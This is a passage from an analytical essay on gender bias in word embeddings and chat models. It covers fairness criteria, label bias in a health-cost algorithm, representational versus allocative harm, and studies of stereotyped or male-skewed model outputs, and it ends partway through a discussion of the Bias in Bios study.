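Fairness researchers have turned "equal treatment" into formulas, and two of the best known show what the labels are for. Let A be an applicant's sex, Ŷ the program's decision (1 for "accept"), and Y the fact it is trying to predict (1 for "qualified"). Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate for both sexes:

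P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires the same acceptance rate among applicants who are equally qualified:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies this only to qualified applicants (y = 1). Checking demographic parity requires only the decisions and the applicants' sex, since its definition does not include Y. Checking the other two criteria also requires the labels.

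Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. A program makes these invented decisions:

| Accepted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 40 of 50 (0.8) | 30 of 50 (0.6) |
| Unqualified applicants | 10 of 50 (0.2) | 10 of 50 (0.2) |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 (0.5) | 40 of 100 (0.4) |

The program fails equalized odds because a qualified man has a 0.8 chance of acceptance and a qualified woman only 0.6. It also fails demographic parity because the overall acceptance rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. But it just passes the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes as a weaker criterion related to demographic parity. Under that rule, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and 0.4 is exactly 80% of 0.5.

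The employer could achieve demographic parity by accepting ten more unqualified women. Both sexes would then have an acceptance rate of 0.5, but qualified women would be no better off. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection, crediting Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and add that a program can end up doing this without anyone intending it when it has little training data about one group. They also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate program. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women were qualified, accepting exactly those 100 people would violate parity but satisfy equalized odds.

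Suppose that in some embedding the word "programmer" has a cosine of 0.3 with "he" and 0.2 with "she". The gap of 0.1 is easy to calculate, but no label shows whether it is an error. The right gap might be zero, if job titles should be neutral. It might be the gap the embedding would have if it reflected the training text perfectly, which is roughly what Ethayarajh and colleagues tried to estimate for word2vec. Or it might be the gap that best matches the share of programmers who are women. An engineer could adjust the vectors towards any of these, but the training data don't show which is fair, and training optimises the vectors only to predict neighbouring words.

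*Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey of the field, says that gender bias in embeddings is commonly defined by comparing a word's cosine similarity to "he" with its cosine similarity to "she". Researchers usually aim for a difference of zero. The survey concludes that existing definitions of a fair embedding may be insufficient.

Removing all gender bias is not right for every purpose. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that occupational stereotypes would be bad in a program that judges job applicants, but would be exactly what a historian needs to work out from old job advertisements whether men or women held the posts.

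Software can find associations without labels, but people still have to judge which are objectionable. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a program that takes an embedding and a list of first names and returns statistically significant associations, without anyone specifying which stereotypes to look for. Crowdworkers then rated which of the results were offensive.

One kind of fairness test does survive without a target. Olfat and Aswani call a compressed dataset fair if no classifier of a chosen type can do much better than chance at inferring the protected attribute from it. If h is such a classifier, Π(x) is a person's compressed record and z is the person's group, they require

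| P(h(Π(x)) = +1 | z = +1) − P(h(Π(x)) = +1 | z = −1) | ≤ Δ

for every h of that type. The benefit is that any later classifier of the same type, whatever it predicts, will have acceptance rates that differ between the groups by no more than Δ. This is demographic parity applied in advance, and it has the same bluntness, because it treats every trace of gender as equally suspect. Olfat and Aswani note that comparing only people with the same outcome would soften it, in the manner of equalized odds. But that requires the outcome labels again. Their test also needs a record for each person, which a table of word vectors doesn't contain.

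### Reuse, and why the missing task matters more than the missing labels

People reuse embeddings because raw text is plentiful and labels are scarce. Google's *text embedding models contain bias* (2018) describes an imaginary developer, Tia, who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative but has few examples. To make the job easier, Tia uses the vectors from an embedding that somebody else trained. Google simulated this with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, which is very little text compared with the billions of words used to train a typical embedding.

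The people who trained that embedding had no reason to think about film reviews and could not have tested for every other use. Bolukbasi and colleagues list document ranking, sentiment analysis and question retrieval among existing uses, and they work through a hypothetical search for "cmu computer science phd student". The directory at Carnegie Mellon University had 127 pages for such students that differed only in the students' names. An embedding improves the search by linking "phd student" with "graduate research assistant", the title in the directory. But it also places computing terms closer to male names, so it would rank the page of a student named John above that of a student named Mary.

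The two pages differ only in a name, so they should rank equally, and an auditor can test the search engine by swapping the names. This test doesn't require outcome labels, but it does require a task. According to Hardt and colleagues, Dwork's group argued that any sound notion of fairness has to be specific to a task, and proposed that similar people should get similar outcomes, using a measure of similarity that fits the decision. Almost any such measure would count two pages that differ only in a name as similar. But for the word "programmer" on its own, there are no people to compare and no outcome for them to receive. The third premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about the missing task than about the missing labels.

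Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that the list of words to treat as neutral should ideally fit the application. They could not know the application, so they recommend erring on the side of neutrality. This default is defensible, but it means choosing which words should be neutral for every later user, including the historian with the old job advertisements.

### A clear target can hide harm

A set task helps an auditor only if its labels record what matters. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined commercial software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The care was for people with complex medical needs, but the software predicted patients' future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

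*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains why that assumption failed. Because access to health care is unequal, white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so their bills are higher. In an invented example, two equally sick patients will cost $10,000 and $7,000, and the software selects everyone above $8,000. Even if it predicted both bills perfectly, the software would exclude the second patient.

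The software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to the account of the study in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. An auditor who compared its predictions with its labels would have found little wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check because cost was a reliable measure of health-care use, though a poor proxy for need. The harm was still large, since removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result also cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. The finding concerns a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit the researchers acknowledged, according to *AI health literacy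 as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

Biased labels also occur outside medicine. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) gives the example of programs that inform bail and parole decisions. These programs are meant to predict who will commit another crime, but the available data record only who was arrested, and police arrest more people in the areas they patrol more heavily.

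Other labels can never be observed, such as whether an applicant rejected by a bank would have repaid the loan. Filling in the hiring table above poses the same problem, because somebody would have to know that the 20 rejected women were qualified. An employer who never hired them would have to judge that from something like an interview score, and the interviewer may have been biased too.

Even accurate and complete labels leave some questions open. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical lenders. One adjusts its credit scores according to the applicant's group, because repayment rates differ between groups. The other scores people only on income, which also differs between groups but directly affects whether they repay. Most people would see profiling only in the first case. But group, score and repayment are related in exactly the same way in both cases, so no test that uses only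 those three can tell the lenders apart.

An auditor also has to choose a fairness criterion. Chouldechova and Roth report a proof that, except in trivial cases, a program can't at once equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of positive predictions across groups.

All this weakens the second premise. A target makes some checks possible, but they may be the wrong ones, and a system that passes them may look safer than it is. Still, having an explicit target helped researchers find the problem in the Obermeyer case. The software predicted a named quantity about identifiable patients, so the researchers could compare it with other information about the same people, such as their chronic illnesses, and see that it was the wrong quantity to predict. They then built a version with a better target, which was fairer and more accurate.

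An embedding gives researchers much less basis for deciding which gender associations to keep than a system with a set task does. Predicting neighbouring words is a stand-in for capturing meaning. Researchers can measure meaning separately, for example with human ratings of how similar two words are, but those measures don't indicate which gender associations to keep. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that standard quality tests gave almost the same scores before and after they removed gender from supposedly neutral words.

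### Predicting text is a target too

A more direct objection to the third premise is that word2vec does have a target. It is trained to predict which words occur near each other, and stereotypes may help it do so. If "nurse" occurs more often near "she" than near "he" in the training text, a vector that reflects this will make better predictions than a neutral one, so the neutral vector is the one in error when judged by that target.

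This objection is correct, but it is a reason for more concern, since the only standard applied in training can reward the stereotype. It doesn't help the embedding's defenders, because a model can predict text well without describing the world well. People don't write about things in proportion to how common they are. Hal Daumé III gives the standard example in a blog post, *language bias and black sheep* (2016). "Black sheep" occurs about 25 times as often as "white sheep" in English, 12 times as often in German and 3 times as often in French, while in Korean "white sheep" is 1.5 times as common. A reader who had never seen a sheep would wrongly conclude from the English, German or French counts that most sheep are black.

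Adam Kalai, one of Bolukbasi's co-authors, replied in the comments that "sheep" is closer to "white" than to "black" in the Google News embedding. As with "male nurse", closeness in the embedding did not simply reflect how often the two words appear together. The correction is fair, and the close match between occupation vectors and employment statistics supports it. But both points concern accuracy, and an employer can't tell from even a perfectly accurate figure for the share of women among programmers whether a particular woman can program. Chouldechova and Roth similarly note that associations that faithfully reflect the text can still worsen existing bias when used, for example by ranking men above equally qualified women in searches for jobs that the embedding links with men.

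An auditor could use the prediction target for one fairness check, measuring whether a language system predicts or processes text by women less accurately than text by men. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) reserves the word "fairness" for gaps of this kind and argues that researchers often confuse them with biased word associations. A system could work equally well on text by women and by men and still place "nurse" near "she", so the prediction target is not useful for judging stereotypes in embeddings.

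### Does the problem disappear once somebody uses the vectors?

On one view, an embedding's lack of a target matters little, because the embedding can't harm anyone until it is used for a task. When an employer uses one to rank résumés, there are applicants and decisions, and perhaps later some evidence of who did the job well. An auditor can then check equalized odds as usual.

Olfat and Aswani argue that bias matters in unsupervised learning even though it makes no predictions about people, because its results still affect them. Analysts use it to look for patterns in data and base policies on what they find. For example, an insurer may sort customers into clusters by their health data and set rates for each cluster. Engineers also feed its output into later programs.

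Bingham and colleagues measured that risk. They took survey responses from five countries and a set of census records, removed sensitive attributes such as age and income, and used an unsupervised method to arrange the people on a map. One axis of the map, which measured how poorly each person's record fitted it, had a correlation of up to 0.85 with a removed attribute. Common alternative methods produced correlations of at most 0.44.

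They also proved what such a correlation implies. If position along an axis has correlation r with membership of one of two groups, and a proportion p of people belong to the first group, then the groups' average positions differ by

|r| σ / √(p(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation of positions along the axis. With r = 0.8 and two groups of equal size, the difference is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 standard deviations. Some possible use of the map will therefore treat the groups at least that differently, namely one that scores people by their position on that axis. But another use might ignore the axis and treat the groups alike. The proof establishes that unequal treatment is possible, not that it will happen, so it is compatible with the objection. It also concerns records of people, and a word embedding is one step further from them.

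Denying someone a job or a loan does take a decision, and that decision can be audited. Experiments are needed to find out how often bias in the vectors affects it. But in practice, an audit happens only if somebody thinks to do it. Tia's labels mark whether a review is positive or negative, not whether the film starred a woman, and Google's simulation measures success with a single score for the whole test set. Tia could collect the extra information, but nothing in the ordinary process of building the classifier would prompt her to.

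The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "more worrying", which is that a bias can more easily go unchecked when a system has no set task. The maker of an embedding can see its associations but not the task it will be used for, and the user who knows the task may not know about the associations. A team that builds a loan program from scratch can see both. The problem matters most when an embedding passes between many people.

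### Chat models and preferred answers

Current chat models complicate the contrast because developers train them in stages. The first stage, pretraining, leaves the model in much the same position as word2vec. It learns to predict the next piece of raw text, with no individuals and no outcomes to check. A later stage, preference training, does supply labels. In its classic form, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A scoring program then learns to give each answer a number r, such that

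P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the same function that word2vec uses to turn a dot product into a probability. If the answers score 2 and 1, the program predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A sexist answer can now count as a mistake during training. If raters consistently reject answers that assume an engineer must be a man, training will make such answers rarer. The word2vec objective includes no such feedback, so the third premise in its original form doesn't apply to a finished chat model.

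But in preference training, the labels apply to answers, not to people as in the hiring example. Suppose a manager asks for a reference letter for Julia and another for Ben, who have identical records. Julia's letter praises her warmth and diligence, and Ben's praises his brilliance. A rater choosing between two drafts of Julia's letter may see nothing wrong with either, because the bias lies in the difference between her letter and Ben's. Developers can catch it by comparing answers to prompts that differ only in the name, but they have to set up that comparison deliberately.

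This may partly explain why the models tested by Bai and colleagues did well on direct questions about stereotypes and badly on indirect word-association tasks, though their results don't establish the cause. Preference labels can also be biased in the same way as medical costs. If raters find the stereotyped letter more natural, training will favour it. Developers now also train many models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Those answers are much less open to this kind of bias, but the problems rarely involve gender.

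The premise about reuse applies even more strongly to chat models, since users invent the tasks as they go. One person asks for a story set in a 1950s typing pool, where it is accurate to make most of the typists women. Another pastes in 30 résumés and asks for the best five. The word2vec vector for "typist" is the same in both cases, but a chat model receives the request along with the text, so it can in principle use the association between typists and women for the story and disregard it for the résumés.

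Caliskan and colleagues recommended something like this in 2017. They wanted developers to spell out acceptable behaviour, and suggested systems that would add explicit rules of conduct to what a program learns from statistics. Their 2016 draft compares this with bringing up children, who pick up prejudices from the language around them but are also taught how to behave. They envisaged separate modules for learned associations and for rules. But preference training usually adjusts the same network that holds the associations, so a developer can't inspect the rules separately and has to test whether the model follows them in each new kind of task.

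## Is a stereotyped association harmful in itself?

Anyone who removes gender stereotypes from an embedding, or tests a chat model for them, assumes that the stereotypes do some damage. But the closeness of the vectors for "nurse" and "she" does not by itself make anyone lose a job. Whether the association alone is harmful depends on what counts as a harm.

### Allocative and representational harm

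In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach divided the harms of machine learning into two kinds. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly denies a person or group a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or job. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it, whether or not anyone loses a loan or job as a result.

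Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction that year in a conference keynote called "The Trouble with Bias". Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports some of the examples. A hypothetical bank program that kept refusing women mortgages would do allocative harm. Google Photos did representational harm when it labelled Black people as gorillas. Nobody was denied a loan because of that label, but few people would call it harmless, and cases like it are the best reason to think that not all harm is allocative.

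According to Packt Hub's write-up of the slides, most research had treated bias as a problem of allocation. A mortgage refusal happens at a definite moment and an auditor can count it, but depictions affect attitudes slowly and are much harder to track. The slides divided harmful depictions into five types, and the first example under "stereotyping" was the 2016 embedding paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Embeddings are a good example because they don't determine who gets a loan or a job, so anything wrong with the vectors themselves must lie in how they represent people.

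A representational harm can also lead to an allocative one. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney reported that Google searches for names common among Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see such an advertisement and reject the applicant. Crawford argued that the advertisements were a problem even outside hiring, because they affected how people saw Black Americans.

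People who accept the distinction still disagree about what makes a stereotyped association harmful. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) treats representational harms as harmful in their own right, because language helps to keep some groups below others. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) defines the harm by its effects on people's minds, which implies that an association is harmless if it never changes what anybody thinks or feels. Others reply that the association is just an accurate record of an unequal society, and that society should change instead of the vectors.

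### "It only reflects society"

The accuracy defence has real evidence behind it, since the gender scores of occupation words in a GloVe embedding correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations. But a high correlation shows only that the scores rise and fall with the shares. It doesn't show that they are the right size, because correlation ignores both the scale and the starting point:

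corr(a + bx, y) = corr(x, y) for any b > 0

If women hold 20%, 50% and 80% of the jobs in three occupations, an embedding that gives the three words gender scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 correlates perfectly with those shares. So do embeddings that give them −0.5, 0 and 0.5, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, although the last set puts all three words on the female side, including the one for the occupation that is 80% male. No formula converts a cosine into a percentage of the workforce, so nobody can say which of these embeddings is accurate. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated that the gender association of stereotyped words was almost 80% larger in word2vec's vectors than in the text, which suggests that word2vec exaggerates the association.

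The defence that an association is accurate also applies to fewer associations than it seems to. Governments publish statistics on who works as a nurse. But the she–he analogies that crowdworkers judged stereotypical in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues also included giggle–chuckle, sassy–snappy and cupcakes–pizzas, and there are no such statistics on who giggles and who chuckles. For most words, an association can be accurate only in the sense that it matches what people have written.

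Even an association that matches the statistics gives little information about any one person. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, where 16 men and four women are programmers, most programmers are men, but 98.4% of the men are not programmers. The headcount also doesn't show whether the four women write worse code than the 16 men. They may write better code if employers set a higher bar for them.

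A defender could answer that a group average is still some evidence when nothing else is known about a person. That can be statistically correct, since an employer who had to guess which of two strangers, a man and a woman, was a programmer would be right more often by guessing the man. The case against using the average then has to be a moral one that doesn't depend on its accuracy, for example that applicants deserve to be judged on their own records.

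The accuracy defence is convincing for some uses. Chien and Danks give the example of an algorithm that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy. That may be acceptable as a description of the present economy, and policymakers might need it to design fairer access to credit. Deleting the association could do harm if lenders then approved loans without the support borrowers needed. The defence works in this example because somebody has named a use for the information, and that use concerns groups. The maker of a general-purpose embedding can't promise that its uses will be named in advance or that they will concern groups.

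Bolukbasi and colleagues discuss the view that people should "debias society rather than word embeddings", and they see no need to choose between the two. They hope debiased embeddings can help in a small way to reduce bias in society, and they say machine learning should at the very least not amplify it. This minimum is hard to argue with, but it doesn't justify setting the gender component of "nurse" to zero, as their method does. Avoiding amplification would only require shrinking that component to its size in the training text, or perhaps to whatever size matched the workforce.

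They prefer zero because they think the danger of discrimination generally outweighs the loss of a statistic that could be useful in some applications. Someone who expects the consequences to be small could reasonably disagree.

Crawford questioned both standards in the keynote, asking "whose idea of neutrality is at work?" Treating the present workforce as neutral needs a justification, because it lets past discrimination set the standard. So does requiring zero gender association for a word that describes a mostly female workforce.

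### What 146 papers left out

Researchers often haven't said which of these positions they hold. Blodgett and colleagues collected all the papers they could find on social bias in language systems up to May 2020, a total of 146. Embeddings were the most common subject, with 54 papers. For each paper, they recorded the harm it cited as its motivation and what its technique measured or reduced. They allowed more than one answer, so a paper can appear in several rows.

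| Concern | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The top row shows the largest mismatch. Thirty papers warned about harms such as lost jobs or loans, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to name a stereotype, describe a possible later effect on a task such as résumé filtering, and then measure only the stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues cite the example of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who justify their concern with "blatantly sexist" embeddings by the risk to real-world systems.

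This habit weakens the argument in two ways. If the harm happens in hiring, a bias score computed from the vectors is only indirect evidence of it. If the stereotype is wrong in itself, the paper doesn't need to appeal to hiring, but it does need to explain why the stereotype is wrong. About a third of the papers gave no moral reason, and many of those were concerned only with system performance.

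Researchers had also used "racial bias" for problems that could harm different people. They applied the term to embeddings that place African-American names near unpleasant words, which could harm the people a text describes, and to filters that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive, which could harm the people who write them. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

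The survey draws on the study of language and society to explain why stereotyped associations are harmful. In this account, group labels mark the boundaries between groups and also carry a ranking of them. People who campaign for gender-fair language similarly believe that writing about women and men more equally will make their social standing more equal. If this is correct, a system that keeps repeating a stereotype helps to maintain a ranking, even if nobody can identify a reader whose mind it changed. But the survey bases its argument for this link on other scholars' work and doesn't test it.

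### Is the harm in the output or in the reader?

Two later papers define representational harm more precisely but disagree about where it lies. Chien and Danks surveyed existing definitions and found that almost all pointed to observable behaviour, such as demeaning language. They argue that the harm is a change in someone's beliefs, attention, feelings or intentions that may leave a person worse off, and that the behaviour is a symptom of it. They describe a borrower whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still approves for a loan. The borrower has lost no resources, but may come to think less of themselves, particularly if the label was wrong.

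Chien and Danks object to the assumption that people who see more negative associations simply come to believe them. People reason about what they read and compare it with their own experience. So the way to find out whether a system does harm is to study its users, and psychologists already have questionnaires for many of the relevant changes, such as increased stress or a sense of not belonging. They admit that a company can't survey people after every interaction and will often have to infer these changes from behaviour.

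Effects too small to notice in one person can still matter in a large group. Suppose a biased careers chatbot lowers each woman's chance of applying for an engineering job by one percentage point. No woman would notice the effect on herself, but out of 100,000 potential women applicants, about 1,000 fewer would apply.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) apply the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of speech to the output of language systems. Austin distinguished between the words someone says, what they do by saying them, and what happens as a result. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and as a result somebody may pass the salt. Corvi and colleagues classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things the output does, like making a request. They classify the harm as a result, which is that the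 output further entrenches a social hierarchy that unfairly gives some groups more power or status than others.

On their account, this entrenchment happens as soon as a system reproduces the hierarchy in its output. They see Chien and Danks's scheme as a complementary account of the changes in readers' beliefs or feelings that may follow, at once or later. The practical advantage is that a researcher can look for harmful outputs without tracking readers for years. The drawback is that the definition assumes even a single stereotyping sentence helps sustain a hierarchy, which a skeptic might doubt, so no experiment on readers could ever show such an output to be harmless.

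Their definition of stereotyping is also stricter than the bias scores for embeddings. A stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other groups, and it presents some characteristic as a mark of genuinely belonging, as in "Real women want children". Flattering statements can qualify too. A high cosine between "nurse" and "she" isn't enough to meet this definition, because it is compatible with "most nurses are women", with "women should be nurses" and with a news report about a nurse who happened to be a woman. Unused vectors have also produced no output. So neither paper's definition makes the association in the vectors a harm by itself. Blodgett and colleagues define the harm more loosely, by how a system represents a group, so the vectors could count under their definition.

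Better definitions haven't yet made measurement easy. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2022) identified four types of representational harm in software that labels images, compared them with five families of fairness measures, and found no one-to-one match between the types and the measures. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people whose job is to evaluate language systems. They often couldn't use the published tests, sometimes because the tests didn't measure what they needed or because of obstacles inside their organisations.

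### Do biased results change what people believe?

People don't read word vectors, so experiments on this question use things people do see, mostly search results. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) ran image searches for the word "person" in the main languages of 52 countries and found more pictures of men in the first 100 results in countries with greater gender inequality. They then showed Americans image results for unfamiliar job titles. People who saw mostly men were more likely to say they would hire a man for the job, according to the news site ThePrint. Those who saw a more balanced set gave more equal judgements and chose a woman more often, according to the World Economic Forum (2022).

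The experiment varied the pictures and measured a choice, so it is good evidence that skewed image results can affect decisions. But participants knew almost nothing about the jobs the researchers chose, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). When someone has no idea who does a job, a page of photographs is the best information available, and it is reasonable to use it. The experiment doesn't show whether the same photographs would change a belief about a familiar job such as nursing.

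In a 2024 *Nature* paper, "Online images amplify gender bias", Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues compared more than a million online images with billions of words of online text. The comparison covered 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", and they found stronger gender associations in the images. They also ran an experiment in which about 450 Americans searched Google for either images or written descriptions of occupations. Afterwards, those who had searched for images linked the occupations more strongly with one gender. Because word embeddings are learned from text, these findings suggest that their biases may be milder than those people meet elsewhere online.

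Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, found no such change. They asked 600 people to imagine searching the photo album on their phones and showed them a page of results containing mistakes. One group saw a mistake that fits a stereotype, such as an oven wrongly found in pictures of women. Another saw the same mistake in pictures of men, and a third saw a neutral mistake, such as a bowl wrongly found in pictures of women. Participants then tagged and captioned images and answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups.

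They think the effects are probably too slow and diffuse for a short experiment to detect. That may be so, but the result is equally consistent with no effect. With about 200 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.1. The questions also matter, because Guilbeault's participants rated the same occupations they had just looked up, while Wang's saw misplaced ovens and then answered much broader questions about women and men.

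The experiments show that biased results can give people a belief where they had none, and can change how they picture a particular job in the short term. There is no evidence that they change general attitudes to women. Reynolds (2022), in *Online search algorithms reflect*, mentions an earlier study in which biased image results affected estimates of how many women hold certain jobs, but Wang and colleagues describe the effects in that line of research as very small. None of this research followed people for years, as testing the claim about social hierarchies would require.

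### Which mistakes hurt, and whom

Wang and colleagues found that stereotyped mistakes upset people. To check which associations count as stereotypes, they first asked 80 Americans about the 80 kinds of object in a standard image collection. More than half of those asked saw a gender stereotype in only 13 of the objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men. Earlier researchers had treated a program's links between women and forks, and between men and keyboards, as stereotypes, but only one of 26 participants linked forks with women, and none of 15 linked keyboards with either sex.

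Next, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found various mistakes, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Another 300 rated how upset, ashamed or distressed a wider range of mistakes made them feel, also from 0 to 9. The table gives the average difference in rating. A positive number means the mistake that fitted a stereotype felt worse.

| Mistake that fits a stereotype, compared with | Women (of 100 people) | Men (of 100 people) | Women (of 300 people) | Men (of 300 people) |
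|---|---|---|---|---|
| a neutral mistake | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| a mistake that goes against a stereotype | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) | 0.25 | −0.34 |

The differences are modest on a ten-point scale, but they were consistent for women. Chien and Danks would count them as evidence of harm because they are changes in how people feel, even though nobody's opinion of women had measurably changed.

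The men's results make it hard to equate harm with hurt feelings. In the larger study, men minded more when software went against a stereotype, and the effect was strongest for things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected in a picture of a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that these men may have felt their masculinity was threatened or been reacting out of hostility to transgender people, and argue that engineers should give such reactions less weight.

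Many readers will agree, but the reason can't come from the ratings. For that, Wang and colleagues have to rely on ideas about whose experience of injustice deserves more trust. This leads back to the question Blodgett and colleagues started with, which is which groups society places below others. A workable account of representational harm probably needs both evidence that people are affected and a defensible view about which effects are unjust.

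### Missing women in current models

Newer chat models avoid many crude stereotypes, but recent studies have found a different problem, which is that the models leave women out of the text. *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, University of Washington, 2026) describes a study by Melanie Walsh and colleagues. They asked six models to continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, using seven animals, such as bears and mice, and four destinations, such as the river and the shop. In 23,800 responses, 57% of the characters had no gender or a neutral one, 41% were male and 2% were female, so about 95% of the male or female characters were male.

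GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male and Gemini 2.5 made 63% male, while the open model Olmo 3 made only 12% male and left 85% neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the highest share of female characters, at 4%. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models. Walsh suspects that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and that this has the side effect of nearly eliminating female characters, but outsiders can't check this when developers keep the details of their models private.

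The accuracy defence is weak here, because there are no real talking bears for the models to reflect. At most they reflect other stories. Walsh had earlier examined 300 popular children's books and found that most kinds of animal were mainly male, with frogs and wolves male more than 90% of the time. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female in the books, but the models made 96% of birds neutral and only 7% of cats female. When 1,300 people continued the same kind of story, they were more likely to make each animal male than female, and Walsh concludes that the models amplify this tendency.

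None of these stories stereotypes anybody on its own. A story about a male bear is unobjectionable, and the problem appears only when someone counts thousands of such stories. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with individual outputs and would need adapting to cover patterns across many outputs. Nobody has yet tested how the stories affect children.

Masculine generics raise a similar issue, and there is more evidence about readers in this case. In French, the masculine plural "les étudiants" can mean male students or students of any gender. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, asked six models questions in French that involved no particular person. Masculine generics appeared in 27.57% of the answers when the questions contained none, and in 78.55% when the questions contained them.

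Part of that jump probably comes from the subject matter, since questions that mention students or bakers tend to get answers that mention people. A fairer comparison counts only nouns for people, and there the share of masculine generics rose from 54–59%, depending on the model, to 77–80%. Inclusive forms that name both genders made up less than 1% of these nouns in every model. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

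Doyen and Todirascu cite psychological experiments showing that readers don't take these masculine forms as neutral. In a 2008 study, French and German speakers read about groups such as beauticians and then judged sentences that mentioned women in the group. The masculine plural led them to picture men, even for jobs that people associate with women. In a 2017 French survey, people who were asked to name a celebrity chose women more often when the question used inclusive or neutral wording. The evidence of an effect on readers is stronger here than for most stereotyped associations, though it concerns what comes to mind in the moment, not lasting beliefs.

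Human writers use masculine generics too. In two collections of French answers written by people, 61% and 65% of the nouns for people were masculine generics, slightly more than in any model's answers to questions that contained none. Counted by answer instead, masculine generics were less common in one of the human collections than in any model's answers. On the count by noun, the models didn't amplify the habit, so the minimum standard that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed would require no change. Yet the experiments suggest that readers of those answers will tend to picture men.

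## Does bias in an embedding reach the decisions made with it?

An embedding affects a decision only through a program that uses its vectors. That program may pass on a gender association, or it may have enough other information to make the association irrelevant. It may also learn a bias from the examples it trains on. Researchers test this by comparing intrinsic measures of the vectors with extrinsic measures, which they compute from the results of a downstream task. An extrinsic measure might be the share of women surgeons that a program recognises as surgeons.

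### Two early examples

Bolukbasi and colleagues never built the search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's, but their example shows how a small bias in the vectors can decide a ranking when the candidates are closely matched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text the two student pages share adds 0.700 to each page's score, the name "John" adds 0.002 and the name "Mary" adds 0.001. John's page then comes first every time. If Mary's page also mentioned a relevant thesis that added 0.050, hers would come first and the names would not affect the order.

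Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested Google Translate on Turkish, which has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". In 2016 the program translated "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Across 50 occupations, it used "he" in most cases and "she" in about a quarter. The gender association of each occupation's word vector almost perfectly predicted the pronoun.

This match doesn't show that the vectors caused the translator's choice of pronoun. The researchers took their associations from GloVe, not from inside Google's translator. Both systems learned from human-written text, which could by itself explain the match. The example does show how a forced choice can exaggerate an association. If women make up 40% of an occupation, a program that picks the likelier pronoun will write "he" every time.

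### Bias in Bios

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) used a much larger test, with 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers found the biographies by searching for lines that began with a name, followed by "is a" and a job title, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The biographies covered 28 common occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns.

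They then trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence. Recruiters do something similar when they use software to search websites for candidates, and a surgeon whom the software doesn't recognise as one may never hear about a job.

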